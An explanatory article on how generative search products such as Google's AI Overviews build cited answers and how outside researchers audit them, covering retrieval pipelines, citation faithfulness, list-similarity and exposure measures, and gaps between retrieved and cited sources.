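# Auditing search systems that combine ranked retrieval with generated answers

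## How does a search system turn a question into a written answer with citations?

A web search engine takes a question or a few keywords and looks for pages that might help. For roughly three decades, it usually returned a ranked list of links, about ten at a time, each with a title and a few lines copied from the page. The person searching chose a link, read the page and decided whether to believe it. Newer products, known as generative search, do some of that work. They retrieve web pages, select some of them, and write one prose answer with links to the sources, either as a single response or as part of a conversation. The most widely seen example is the AI Overview, a generated summary that Google shows on its results page for some queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 2 billion users.

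An audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour, usually by people outside the company that runs it, to find bias, error or other harm. Social scientists developed the method to detect discrimination by people, and researchers later applied it to software. Auditors send an algorithm a planned set of queries, record the responses, and infer from them how the algorithm behaves. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, did this in June 2023 with ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity. They submitted 48 queries a day to each for a week, and did so by hand because two of the three companies forbade automatic collection. An audit of generative search tests a piece of prose rather than a ranked list. That prose has passed through half a dozen or more stages, and a mistake at any of them can end up in the text.

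### Parametric memory and retrieved text

A language model writes the answer. Developers train the model on a huge body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, which come to encode many facts. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. Its two weaknesses for search are that it stops at the training date and comes with no source.

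Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed and named retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In RAG, a language model writes its answer with retrieved documents placed in its input. Their system had a retriever, which finds and orders documents, and a generator, which writes the answer. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for each question. The retriever returned the passages whose lists had the largest inner product with the question's list (a standard measure of how closely two such lists line up). The generator, a 400-million-parameter model named BART, then wrote an answer from the question and a retrieved passage joined end to end. Replacing the Wikipedia copy with a newer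 one can change the answers without retraining.

A generator that receives retrieved passages still draws on its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still got 11.8% right when no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a system that could only copy would have scored zero. When the system wrote about Hemingway, a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the word "Sun", but no single passage had much influence after that. BART, the system's generator, could finish the title on its own when given just "The Sun". BART was tiny by present standards, so 11.8% is not a sound estimate for a current product. But current systems also mix the two sources, so a list of citations is not automatically a record of where an answer came from.

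Conversational search adds the earlier turns of the conversation as an input, because a person can ask a follow-up that makes no sense without them. The question, the earlier turns and the retrieved text together form the context, which is everything the generator is given when it writes. By mid-2023, Bing Chat and Perplexity both combined a search index with a language model. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Mode*, dates Google's conversational product, AI Mode, to an experiment for paying US subscribers in March 2025.

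### One question, step by step

Google's documentation for *Grounding with Google Search*, a tool that lets outside developers connect a Gemini model to web search, includes a sample record of how the question "Who won the euro 2024?" is processed. The sample shows several steps that are hidden on an ordinary results page, though consumer products may differ in the details.

The first step is deciding whether to search at all. In the sample, the model produces a short note that it needs the result of the final, and a search follows. For AI Overviews, Google's ordinary search runs regardless, and the decision, called activation, is whether to add a generated answer to it. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, overviews appear only when the company's systems judge that they add something to classic search, and often they don't appear.

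The system next rewrites the question as one or more search queries. The sample record has a single query, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". In a mid-2026 version of the same documentation, Google showed two queries for the same question, the second being "who won euro 2024". Harder questions get more queries, which Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, for chemical-free removal and for prevention. Rijo reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, put the number at tens, hundreds or even thousands of queries for a single request in AI Mode. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that its search typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries. Rewriting is also the first step that draws on earlier turns of a conversation. If the football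 fan goes on to ask "Who scored?", the system has to add the match to the query, because a search engine can do little with those two words alone.

Each query then goes to a search index, and the retriever returns candidate pages. Google says its core ranking systems, which produce its ordinary results, handle this stage. However, Rijo reports that experiments by the agency DEJAN, published in May 2025, suggested that AI Mode draws on FastSearch, a faster retrieval layer with lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed this. A company can also generate answers using another company's retriever. For business and university accounts, OpenAI may send queries to Microsoft's Bing, and may get sports results, weather and similar facts from specialist data suppliers. A question about a football final could plausibly be answered from a supplier's data, without using a web page.

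Retrieval tends to return more text than the generator can use, so a system may rerank the candidates by having a slower model score each one against the question. Lewis and colleagues compared their question-answering system, which had no reranker, with one that reranked passages using a network that processed the question and passage together. Theirs still scored higher on three of four test sets, so reranking is optional. The system then picks the passages that look most relevant and places them in the generator's context. A thousand-word match report might contribute only the line with the score. Text left out at this point can't inform the answer, however high its page ranked.

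The generator then produces the answer, which in the sample is two sentences stating that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final and that the title was Spain's record fourth. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the context and the tokens already written. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same context can lead to different wordings and occasionally to different answers.

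Citations link parts of the generated answer to pages. The sample record links the first sentence (characters 0 to 56) to Al Jazeera and the second to UEFA, the tournament's organiser. The mid-2026 version linked the second sentence to both sources.

The system displays the answer in the last stage. Google places an AI Overview above the ranked results and usually hides the lower part of a long one behind a "Show more" button, although Kerns (2026) reported in August, in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, that some now open fully expanded on desktop computers. In ChatGPT, a Sources button opens a list that mixes the cited pages with other relevant links, so an auditor cannot assume that every link in the list is a citation. An outsider usually sees only the original question and the finished page.

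### Three ways to attach a citation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways the first sentence could have got its link to Al Jazeera. They differ in when the system brings in the source.

A system can write an answer first and find sources for it later. The generator answers from parametric memory, and a separate search then finds a page that agrees. That page may be excellent for checking the claim, but the generator didn't use it to write the answer.

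The system can also retrieve pages first, write an answer without citations, and add citations afterwards through a second search. The pages retrieved first could shape the text, but the citations come from the second search and may point to different pages. A reader might see UEFA cited for a sentence that the generator based on a newspaper report. Wallat and colleagues regard the citations from both this method and the previous one as unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model arrived at its answer. That is perhaps a little strong for this method, since the second search could happen to find a page that the generator did use.

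The remaining option is for the generator to produce text and citations together, using retrieved pages already in its context. A citation can then record what the generator relied on, but this isn't guaranteed. A model that already has the fact in parametric memory can write "Spain" and cite whichever page happens to mention Spain. The finished text looks the same in every case. Deployed products may also mix the methods. Google, for example, says its models keep identifying supporting pages while a response is being generated.

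### The process as a formula

Write q for the question, h for the conversation so far, D for the retrieved set of documents and y for the answer. Then:

p(y | q, h) = Σ_D p(D | q, h) p(y | q, h, D)

The left side is the probability that the system gives answer y to question q after conversation h. An auditor estimates it by asking the question many times and counting how often each answer appears. The first factor on the right, p(D | q, h), is the probability that the system ends up with the set D. It covers the steps that determine what evidence the generator gets, from the decision to search through rewriting, retrieval, reranking and selection. The second factor, p(y | q, h, D), is the probability that the generator writes y once D is in the context. It reflects how the generator handles evidence, including how far it falls back on parametric memory. The Σ means that we multiply the two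 factors for every possible D and add up the results. D is the empty set when the system doesn't search.

A hypothetical case shows why the split between retrieval and generation matters. Suppose people ask whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs. One system retrieves manufacturers' pages 80% of the time and veterinary pages 20% of the time. Its generator answers "yes" in 90% of cases with manufacturers' pages and 30% with veterinary pages, so the overall probability of a "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A second system retrieves the two sets equally often, and its generator answers "yes" in 96% of cases with manufacturers' pages and 60% with veterinary pages. Its overall probability is the same, at 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.78. An auditor who saw only the answers could not tell that the first system has lopsided retrieval while the second has a generator that leans towards "yes" even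 when given veterinary pages.

The formula extends one from Lewis and colleagues, who summed over single passages and had no term for a conversation. Their system computed the sum by finding an answer's probability under each of the top few passages and combining the results. A typical current product instead retrieves one set of documents, puts it all in the context and writes one answer, so the sum describes what would happen over many repetitions. The formula also assumes that retrieval ends before writing begins. If a product searches again halfway through an answer, the later documents depend on the text already written, and the formula needs a longer chain of factors instead of two.

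### Four kinds of product

For a minority of queries, Google shows an AI Overview, a written summary above the ranked results, without the user choosing it. A custom Gemini model writes the summary, working with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. AI Mode has its own tab, gives a written answer instead of the ranked list, and takes follow-up questions. Google warns that the two may use different models and techniques and will show different responses and links, so each needs its own audit. They have become less separate since January 2026, when, according to the trade site PPC Land, follow-up questions on an AI Overview began opening a conversation in AI Mode.

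Chatbots with a search tool, such as ChatGPT, can answer with or without the web, while an engine such as Perplexity's Sonar always searches. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared the two types in September 2025 on 249 questions, each asking for the capital of a country or territory. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for which search was optional, never searched and answered every question correctly. Search was also optional for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it searched on every question. Sonar searched every time too, with 8.66 links on average, and was always right. The only error came from an AI Overview, which gave Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, the country.

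Optional search did worse on recent events. When Kirsten and colleagues sent the trending query "ricky hatton cause of death", GPT-4o with the search tool wrongly reported that Hatton, a British boxer who had just died, was alive.

Those models are now more than a year old, and the generator inside a product can change quickly. According to Rijo, AI Mode began on Gemini 2.0 and had moved through 2.5 and 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash by May 2026. On 12 November 2026, Google brought Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search worldwide (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). It is the default in AI Mode for everyone, but AI Overviews use it only for the hardest questions, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. Google had announced this kind of routing with Gemini 3. Because of it, two queries sent a minute apart in the same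 audit may go to different generators.

The new model affects the search as well as the writing. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) quotes Stein, who runs the Search product, as crediting it with better query fan-out and a broader range of links. Southern adds that the launch came two days into a core update, one of Google's periodic broad revisions of its ranking systems. Both factors in the formula therefore changed in the same week, and an auditor comparing answers from before and after that week could not tell from the answers alone which change caused any difference.

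## How were ranked search results audited, and what did the methods assume?

Concern about rigged search systems predates the web. American Airlines and IBM launched SABRE, a computerised flight-booking system, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to sell seats on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American's employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when a better one was further down. The employees began choosing sorting rules that favoured American's flights, which they called "screen science". When competitors complained, the airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984, US regulators ordered operators of reservation systems to give their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

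Web search engines guard their ranking rules as trade secrets, so outsiders have to study the rules by testing the engines. Sandvig and colleagues modeled their approach on the audits of racial discrimination in housing that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s. In a common later version, researchers send employers equally good CVs, some under the name Emily and others under the name Lakisha, and count the replies. The researchers choose at random which name each employer gets, so a consistent gap in replies must come from the name.

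### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit an online platform, but not all of them use the random assignment that made the CV studies convincing.

In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. This shows the rules that a company wrote down but reveals much less about their effects, because nobody writes an explicit instruction to discriminate, and a ranking depends on the data as much as on the code. After the discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers argued in public about what part of it did. Publishing the code also helps spammers, though a company could give it to a trusted third party instead.

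A noninvasive user audit collects what users saw, either by surveying them or by having them share their queries and results. The main advantage is that the users and their histories are real. But the researcher varies nothing, so if poorer users get worse results, the cause might be their location, their wording or something else. Surveys also rely on memory, which is unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% in other surveys that compared what people reported with what they had done. A browser extension that saves the pages avoids relying on memory, but many people won't share their searches about health or money.

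A scraping audit uses a script to send many requests and save the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. Scraping can show what a system returns at a scale no survey could match, but it can't show why unless the researcher also varies something. In 2014 it also carried legal risk in the United States, and one of the paper's co-authors had received advice that it was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

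A sock puppet audit, in which programs pose as users with invented profiles, is the closest match to the CV study. A researcher can create two accounts that differ only in stated gender, send the same queries from both, and attribute any consistent difference in the results to gender. The researcher can't tell from this design how common such differences are among real users, who vary in many ways at once. The method also relies on deception, and enough false accounts could in principle alter the system under test.

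In a crowdsourced audit, paid workers or volunteers, rather than programs, run the researcher's queries and send back the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, largely for legal reasons. They found it absurd that a researcher could lawfully hire people to run scripted queries but could not use a program that imitated a person. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that the recruits don't resemble the public.

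### Separating personalisation from noise

Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* popularised the fear that search engines were hiding information from people by tailoring results to their tastes. In the autumn of 2012, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues used real users and sock puppets to test how far Google tailored its results (*Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, 2013).

Two people can get different results for the same query without any personalisation. Google may update its index between the two searches, or the searches may reach data centres with slightly different copies of it. Google also runs A/B tests, in which it shows an altered page to some users to see whether they click more. Hannak and colleagues dealt with timing and data centres by sending matching queries at the same moment to one fixed Google address. They couldn't switch off the A/B tests, so they measured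 their effect by including two accounts with identical settings and histories in each experiment. They treated any difference between those two accounts as noise and counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation.

To measure personalisation for real users, the researchers paid 200 Americans $2 each to let a web page run 80 searches while they were logged in to Google. Two new accounts ran each query at the same time. The users' results differed from the new accounts' results more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other, and the gap averaged 11.7% of results. Shop names such as "gap" and "hollister" were among the most personalised queries, often because Google listed local branches, while "what is gout" was among the least. The true figure was probably higher, because the study had to use an unencrypted version of Google with some personalisation turned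 off.

Earlier searches could also affect the results. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, from a computer in Boston, Google returned results about the chain in Hawaii as well as the Boston shop. They called this the carry-over effect. To find out how long it lasted, they ran two browsers side by side. One searched for "test", waited, and then searched for "touring", while the other searched only for "touring". When the wait was under ten minutes, the two lists shared about seven of ten results, and the first browser got pages about Turing tests. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so all the later experiments left 11 minutes between queries. The wait was sensible for audits that treated the influence of earlier searches as contamination, but it would prevent an auditor of conversational search from studying that influence, which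 is necessary there.

Hannak and colleagues used sock puppet accounts to find what caused differences in search results. The accounts in each set differed in one feature and ran 120 queries a day for a week. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. Gender, age, choice of browser and invented histories of searching, clicking and browsing had no effect distinguishable from noise, though the researchers cautioned that a longer history might have had one.

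*Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) adapted the sock puppet method for monitoring search engines. Its virtual agents are ordinary browsers controlled by an extension. Each agent types a query, scrolls to the bottom of the page and moves on to the next page until it has about 50 results, then does the same for news, images and videos. It deletes its cookies and history after every query to remove personalisation from past searches, which Hannak and colleagues had tried to measure. All the agents start a new query together every seven minutes. Several agents share each set of conditions so that the audit can measure how much the results vary at random.

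Between February 2020 and May 2021, the team ran 15 collections across eight search engines, using between 20 and 720 virtual agents on rented machines in up to six regions. In the most complete collection, 360 agents gathered about 3,170 pages every seven minutes. The paper tests the equipment more than the search engines, and it reports several failures. In one collection in October 2020, 99% of the Firefox agents obtained Google's text results but only 30% of the Chrome agents did, because Google detected the Chrome agents as bots more often. The Russian engine Yandex blocked agents that sent too many requests, and the team's own server could not keep up with 720 agents. One engine's spelling correction changed the Spanish query "protesta" to "protestant", so an auditor who didn't check would have collected results for the wrong word. These failures don't rule out using virtual agents,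 but a sample size is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how many agents retrieved the right pages.

### How similar are two lists?

Suppose that two accounts search for whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs and get these results:

| Position | List A | List B | Pages shared so far | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | manufacturer | vet | 0 | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | vet | manufacturer | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
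| 3 | newspaper | university | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | forum | newspaper | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of pages the lists share, divided by the number of distinct pages in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the lists share three pages out of five, so J = 0.6. Two ten-link lists with nine links in common score 9/11, or 0.82. In Hannak and colleagues' location test, accounts in different states had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.91, which works out at roughly one changed link in every two searches, although they took it to mean that the lists generally differed by one result.

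Jaccard also ignores order, so the swap at the top of the two weedkiller lists does not affect it. Hannak and colleagues added edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. The edit distance between these lists is 3, for swapping the first two pages, inserting the university and deleting the forum. But edit distance counts a swap at the bottom of the page the same as one at the top.

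Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common. It starts from the agreement column in the table. Agreement at depth d is the number of pages that appear in the top d of both lists, X_d, divided by d. RBO is a weighted average of the agreement at every depth:

RBO(A, B) = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) × X_d / d

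The sum runs from d = 1 to infinity. The persistence p, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. It is the probability that a hypothetical reader goes on from each result to the next, so the reader looks at 1/(1 − p) results on average. That is ten when p is 0.9 and two when p is 0.5.

Real lists are finite. The usual solution, which Corsi and Urbano (2024) set out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, is to assume that agreement beyond the end of the lists stays at its last measured value. For two lists of length k, this adds p^k × X_k / k to the sum over the measured depths. With p = 0.9, the weedkiller lists have an RBO of 0.69, of which 0.20 comes from the four measured depths and 0.49 from the assumption. If none of the unseen results matched, the RBO would be 0.40, and if they matched as closely as possible, it would be 0.85. Even with ten results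 in each list, depths beyond the tenth carry 35% of the weight at p = 0.9.

RBO also depends on p. At p = 0.5, the RBO of the same two lists falls to 0.43 because the disagreement about the top result counts for more. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) still use Jaccard and RBO to compare the sources behind Google's different products. They set p to 0.9, as is standard for engines that return about ten results, so their RBO values are not comparable with those from audits that used a different p.

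### Who gets the attention?

RBO compares lists, but a publisher cares more about its own page. Exposure is the share of users' attention that a source is expected to receive. To calculate it, an auditor needs a weight for each position, and the same geometric series will serve. In the family of measures that Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, position d has a weight of (1 − p)p^(d−1). Dividing by the total weight of the n positions on the page turns the weights into shares. For a page at rank r:

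E(r) = p^(r−1) / (1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1))

For the weedkiller lists this gives:

| Page | List A, p = 0.9 | List B, p = 0.9 | List A, p = 0.5 | List B, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| manufacturer | 29% | 26% | 53% | 27% |
| vet | 26% | 29% | 27% | 53% |
| newspaper | 24% | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| forum | 21% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| university | 0% | 24% | 0% | 13% |

A change from List A to List B moves 26% of all exposure from one page to another if p is 0.9, and 40% if p is 0.5. The manufacturer's loss is barely noticeable at 0.9, but at 0.5 it loses half its audience. The lists are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from p, the auditor's assumption about readers.

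A ranking can satisfy readers and still be unfair to publishers. Sandvig and colleagues give an example from 2010, when the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google Health always came first in his searches for health keywords. Google's competitors had reason to complain, but readers had little, because someone looking up a symptom might have been just as happy with Google Health as with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group.

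Fairness of exposure, a standard for judging such cases, requires attention to be proportional to merit, which usually means relevance to the query. If m is a page's merit, E/m should be the same for every page. Ranked lists almost inevitably fail this test. Suppose expert raters give the manufacturer's page 0.80 for relevance and the vet's page 0.79. At p = 0.5, List A gives the manufacturer twice the exposure for a difference in merit of 0.01. No single list can fix this, because one page has to come first. An engine could alternate the two orders so that each page averages 40%, and an auditor would then have to average exposure over many searches before calling the system unfair. The same calculation works for groups, such as local and national newspapers.

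Merit is hard to define. Click data is plentiful, but people click on what is at the top, so an auditor who measured merit by clicks would find almost any existing ranking fair.

Auditors who care about what readers learn often score the results by domain instead. They rate each website's credibility, perhaps using a panel of journalists, or its political leaning, perhaps using how often each party's supporters share its links. A list's score is the average of its domains' scores, weighted by exposure. Suppose credibility runs from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer scores 0.5, the vet 0.9, the newspaper 0.7, the forum 0.2 and the university 1. With p = 0.9, List A scores 0.59 and List B scores 0.78.

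Scoring whole websites lets one table of scores cover millions of pages, but it is crude, because a reliable newspaper can publish a bad article and a partisan site can reprint a sound news agency report. The problem is worse for large platforms. A single score for YouTube would have to cover both medical lectures and videos promoting miracle cures, and Ulloa and colleagues cite an audit of five search engines that found video results concentrated on YouTube.

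### What the methods took for granted

All these methods treat the output as a list of documents that already exist on the web, so an auditor can reduce a results page to ten addresses. This was already a simplification in 2012. Hannak and colleagues recorded only the main link of each result, and where a box had no link, such as a definition from Google Dictionary, they entered a label like "Dictionary". Their sample page for the query "coughs" includes a box with one-line descriptions of bronchitis and asthma, which Google described as drawn from at least ten websites. They would have recorded that whole box as "Related". Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, audited both the ranking and the components that made up the page, such as embedded tweets.

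Auditors also assumed that the list of results fully recorded what the engine had selected. A search engine considers far more pages than it shows, but a page that never appears can't inform the reader, so saving the list saved everything that mattered. Featured snippets weakened this assumption. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one page and displays prominently, usually above the other results. Google chooses the passage as well as the page, so two audits could record the same address even though one group of readers had seen a warning and the other a reassurance. Some researchers did examine the text, including Hu and colleagues, whose audit of partisanship in Google's snippets appears in Ulloa and colleagues' list of earlier audits.

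RBO and exposure measures assume that attention falls with position in a known way. There is good evidence that it falls. Travel agents picked the first flight on the SABRE screen, and Grossman and colleagues cite a figure of over 97% for the share of clicks that go to the first page of results. The exact rate is much less certain, and RBO's p = 0.9 is a convention. A featured snippet can also satisfy a reader without a click, and a large box halfway down the page may draw attention away from the links above it. There may be no ranking within a written answer.

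An auditor who sends each query once assumes that two identical requests return nearly the same output. Hannak and colleagues used paired accounts because A/B tests had already cast doubt on this assumption, although the variation was modest, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.9 even from one day to the next. But averages can hide important differences, such as whether a suicide-prevention box appears, which matters far more to someone in danger than the order of the links. Ulloa and colleagues describe experiments by Haim and colleagues on searches related to suicide, which found that Google's decision to show the box was arbitrary, though persistent over time. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews vary more between runs than ranked results do.

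Audits of ranked results assumed that a search engine selects content but doesn't write it, and generated answers undermine this assumption more than any other. If a ranked result was false, someone else had published the falsehood, and the auditor only had to ask why the engine had ranked it so high. The assumption also let auditors use a domain's score as the score for a result from that domain. A featured snippet may mislead by taking a sentence out of context, but its words still come from the page, whereas a generated answer can contain a mistake that appears in none of its sources. The pages behind the AI Overview that mistook Atlanta for the capital of the country of Georgia may all have been correct, and an auditor who scored only their domains would have found nothing wrong.

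## What can an outside auditor see, and what must companies disclose?

An auditor can test only the stages of a search system they can observe. Suppose someone asks whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs. In a browser, they see the answer and perhaps four links. A developer can send the same question through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and may also get back the search queries and a list of retrieved pages. An engineer at the company can check its logs, which could include pages that the retriever found but the generator never received.

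| Step | Browser | API | Company insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search or to show an answer | whether an answer appeared | usually whether a search took place | the rule or score behind the decision |
| Rewriting the question | little or nothing | often the queries, sometimes in order | every query, in order |
| Retrieving pages | the cited pages | a list of results, perhaps incomplete | all the candidates |
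| Reranking and selecting text | nothing | little or nothing | the scores and the chosen passages |
| Writing | the finished text | the finished text and a few settings | the whole context and the exact model |
| Adding citations | the links | the links, sometimes tied to sentences | when and how the system attached each link |
| Display | the whole page, including adverts | nothing | every layout under test |

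The last column lists what a company is in a position to record. Outsiders mostly don't know how much of it any company keeps.

Even the data that an auditor can see in a browser takes work to collect. Google keeps changing the code of its results page, so the crawler that Xu and colleagues built found AI Overviews by looking for a small icon beside the words "AI Overview" rather than a fixed label in the code. It then clicked "Show more" and copied the text. For seven queries, the page contained a hidden message that no overview was available, which a careless script would have counted as an overview. The crawler typed each query one character at a time, with random pauses, to make Google less likely to recognise it as a bot. When Google demanded a CAPTCHA, the crawler put the query back in the queue, up to 20 times, rather than trying to solve the CAPTCHA.

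Through this effort, the researchers collected the ordinary results and adverts around each overview, which a language model API would have left out. They still could not see why an overview appeared for some queries and not others. Google says it holds back overviews on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it publishes no thresholds or list of topics, so the researchers had to infer the pattern from 55,393 queries.

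An API lets an auditor see more and control some settings. Some APIs let a developer switch search off, set the user's country, or choose how much web text the generator receives. But they don't normally let an outsider replace one retrieved page with another, which is necessary to test a citation's causal effect. An insider could run that test, and would need to even with a complete log, because the log shows which pages the generator received but not which ones it relied on.

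### A list of citations is not a search trace

A search trace is the record of the queries a system issued and the pages it retrieved, whether or not it cited them. Suppose the weedkiller system retrieves six pages warning that the product can harm dogs and four saying that it is safe once dry. The system answers that the product is safe and cites the four. An auditor with only the citations would probably conclude that the retriever had found one-sided evidence. With the trace, the auditor could see that the retriever had found the warnings, and that the fault lay in the selection of text or in the generator.

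An answer can also cite pages that are not in the search trace, for example when the generator produces a web address from its parameters. If R is the set of pages in the trace and C is the set of cited pages, then |R| − |R ∩ C| pages in the trace were not cited, and any page in C but not in R was cited without a recorded search.

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the attribution gap as the number of relevant pages a system visited minus the number it cited. They measured it in conversations from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two models and compare the answers. The data covers about 7,000 queries from 3,642 users in March and April 2025. Two of 11 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity answered each query, and 13,929 answers remained after cleaning.

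LMArena's own citation counts contained errors, so the researchers recounted the citations from the raw logs. They treated addresses that differed only in tracking codes as the same page. They dropped numbered citations that pointed to nothing and links to pages missing from the log. They also assumed that every page in a log was relevant, reasoning that the company had already filtered out irrelevant pages.

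| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Across all three families, 15.6% of answers had no logged page and 30% had no citation. (The paper's abstract says that Sonar cites only three to four pages, but the median in its own table is five.)

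The raw medians don't allow for differences in topic or length, so Strauss and colleagues also fitted a two-part statistical model. One part estimates the probability that an answer has any gap, and the other estimates the size of the gap when there is one. The expected gap is the product:

E[gap] = P(gap > 0) × E[gap | gap > 0]

For a standard question about current affairs, with five retrieved pages and an answer of about 2,100 characters, the results were:

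| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a gap | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Expected uncited pages | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

Gemini and Sonar look almost identical here, partly because the model's estimates assume five retrieved pages for both. Sonar typically retrieved ten, and each extra page raised the expected number of uncited pages by about 13%, so the estimate of 3.12 uncited pages is probably too low for a typical Sonar answer.

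In a second analysis, the researchers compared the two answers to each question and measured how many extra citations a model gave for each extra page in its log. The results ranged from 0.19 to 0.45. Most of that range appeared between models from the same company, with one version of Sonar that has a reasoning step scoring 0.44 and another without it scoring 0.19. The researchers conclude that attribution is a design choice rather than a technical limit. This seems right about the range of behaviour, though a lower figure isn't always worse, since a system that reads ten reports of the same football result doesn't need to cite them all.

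The paper calls the gap "exploitation" of publishers, but the word doesn't fit every case. The gap includes answers written without any search, yet some of the conversations were about games or creative writing, and a poem may not need a source. Gemini's 92% may also be partly due to how its API works. The researchers counted links in the text of the answer, but in Google's sample record the links are in a separate list that ties each one to a range of characters, and a developer has to insert them. This count could therefore miss citations that the API had supplied.

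### Signs of trimmed logs

In these figures, GPT-4o has the highest citation rate of the three, with nearly every visited page cited. Strauss and colleagues think it more likely that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the log before releasing it than that GPT-4o cited nearly everything it visited.

Three findings suggest that OpenAI's API does not report every page its search visits. The number of pages visited is suspiciously close to the number cited, with a median of two for each. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that were not in its log, so either the log was incomplete or the model cited them from memory. And when the researchers used OpenAI's search through its ordinary interface, they saw far more website visits than the API reported.

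This evidence is not conclusive. The paper acknowledges that the missing 7% could come from parametric memory, and the check of the interface was small and reported in a footnote. The interface may also run a different system from the API and actually visit more pages. But all three signs suggest trimming, and together they make it more likely than perfect attribution.

The possibility of deleting pages from logs makes the attribution gap a weaker score for comparing companies. If a system retrieves ten pages and cites five, its gap is five. The company can reduce that to zero by citing the other five or by deleting them from the log. Deletion is easier, and an auditor who ranked companies by their measured gap would reward it. The gap can also overstate the number of uncredited pages, because a page in the log may have been useless to the generator. So a measured gap is neither an upper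 nor a lower limit on the number of pages that went uncredited.

### What current APIs return

APIs have changed since the spring of 2025, and they still differ. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) audited three engines with 80 Italian shopping questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They asked each question ten times with and without web search, and with and without a description of the buyer, collecting 19,200 answers.

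| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its searches in order | yes | no | no |
| Searched the web when allowed to | 98% | 44% | 100% |
| Average sources returned per answer | 4.6 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

Monaco and colleagues could compare search queries on all three engines, but only GPT-5.5's API showed which search came first. They say that Perplexity returns every result it retrieves, but they don't say this of the other two engines. The last row therefore can't show whether Perplexity read more than the others or only disclosed more.

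The order of the searches matters because GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it has seen any web page. The questions named no brands, so any brand in that query must have come from the model's parametric memory. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were in its first search, compared with 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. When Gemini searched for a brand, the researchers could not tell whether the name came from the model's memory or from a page it had just read.

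When a system returns a list of sources, an auditor can also check whether the names in an answer appear in any of them. For GPT-5.5 and Perplexity, more than 95% of brand mentions did. For Gemini, 61% did, but another 25% could not be classified because at least one source was unreadable. A trace that contains only URLs is less useful when the auditor can't open the pages.

### Does an API show what users see?

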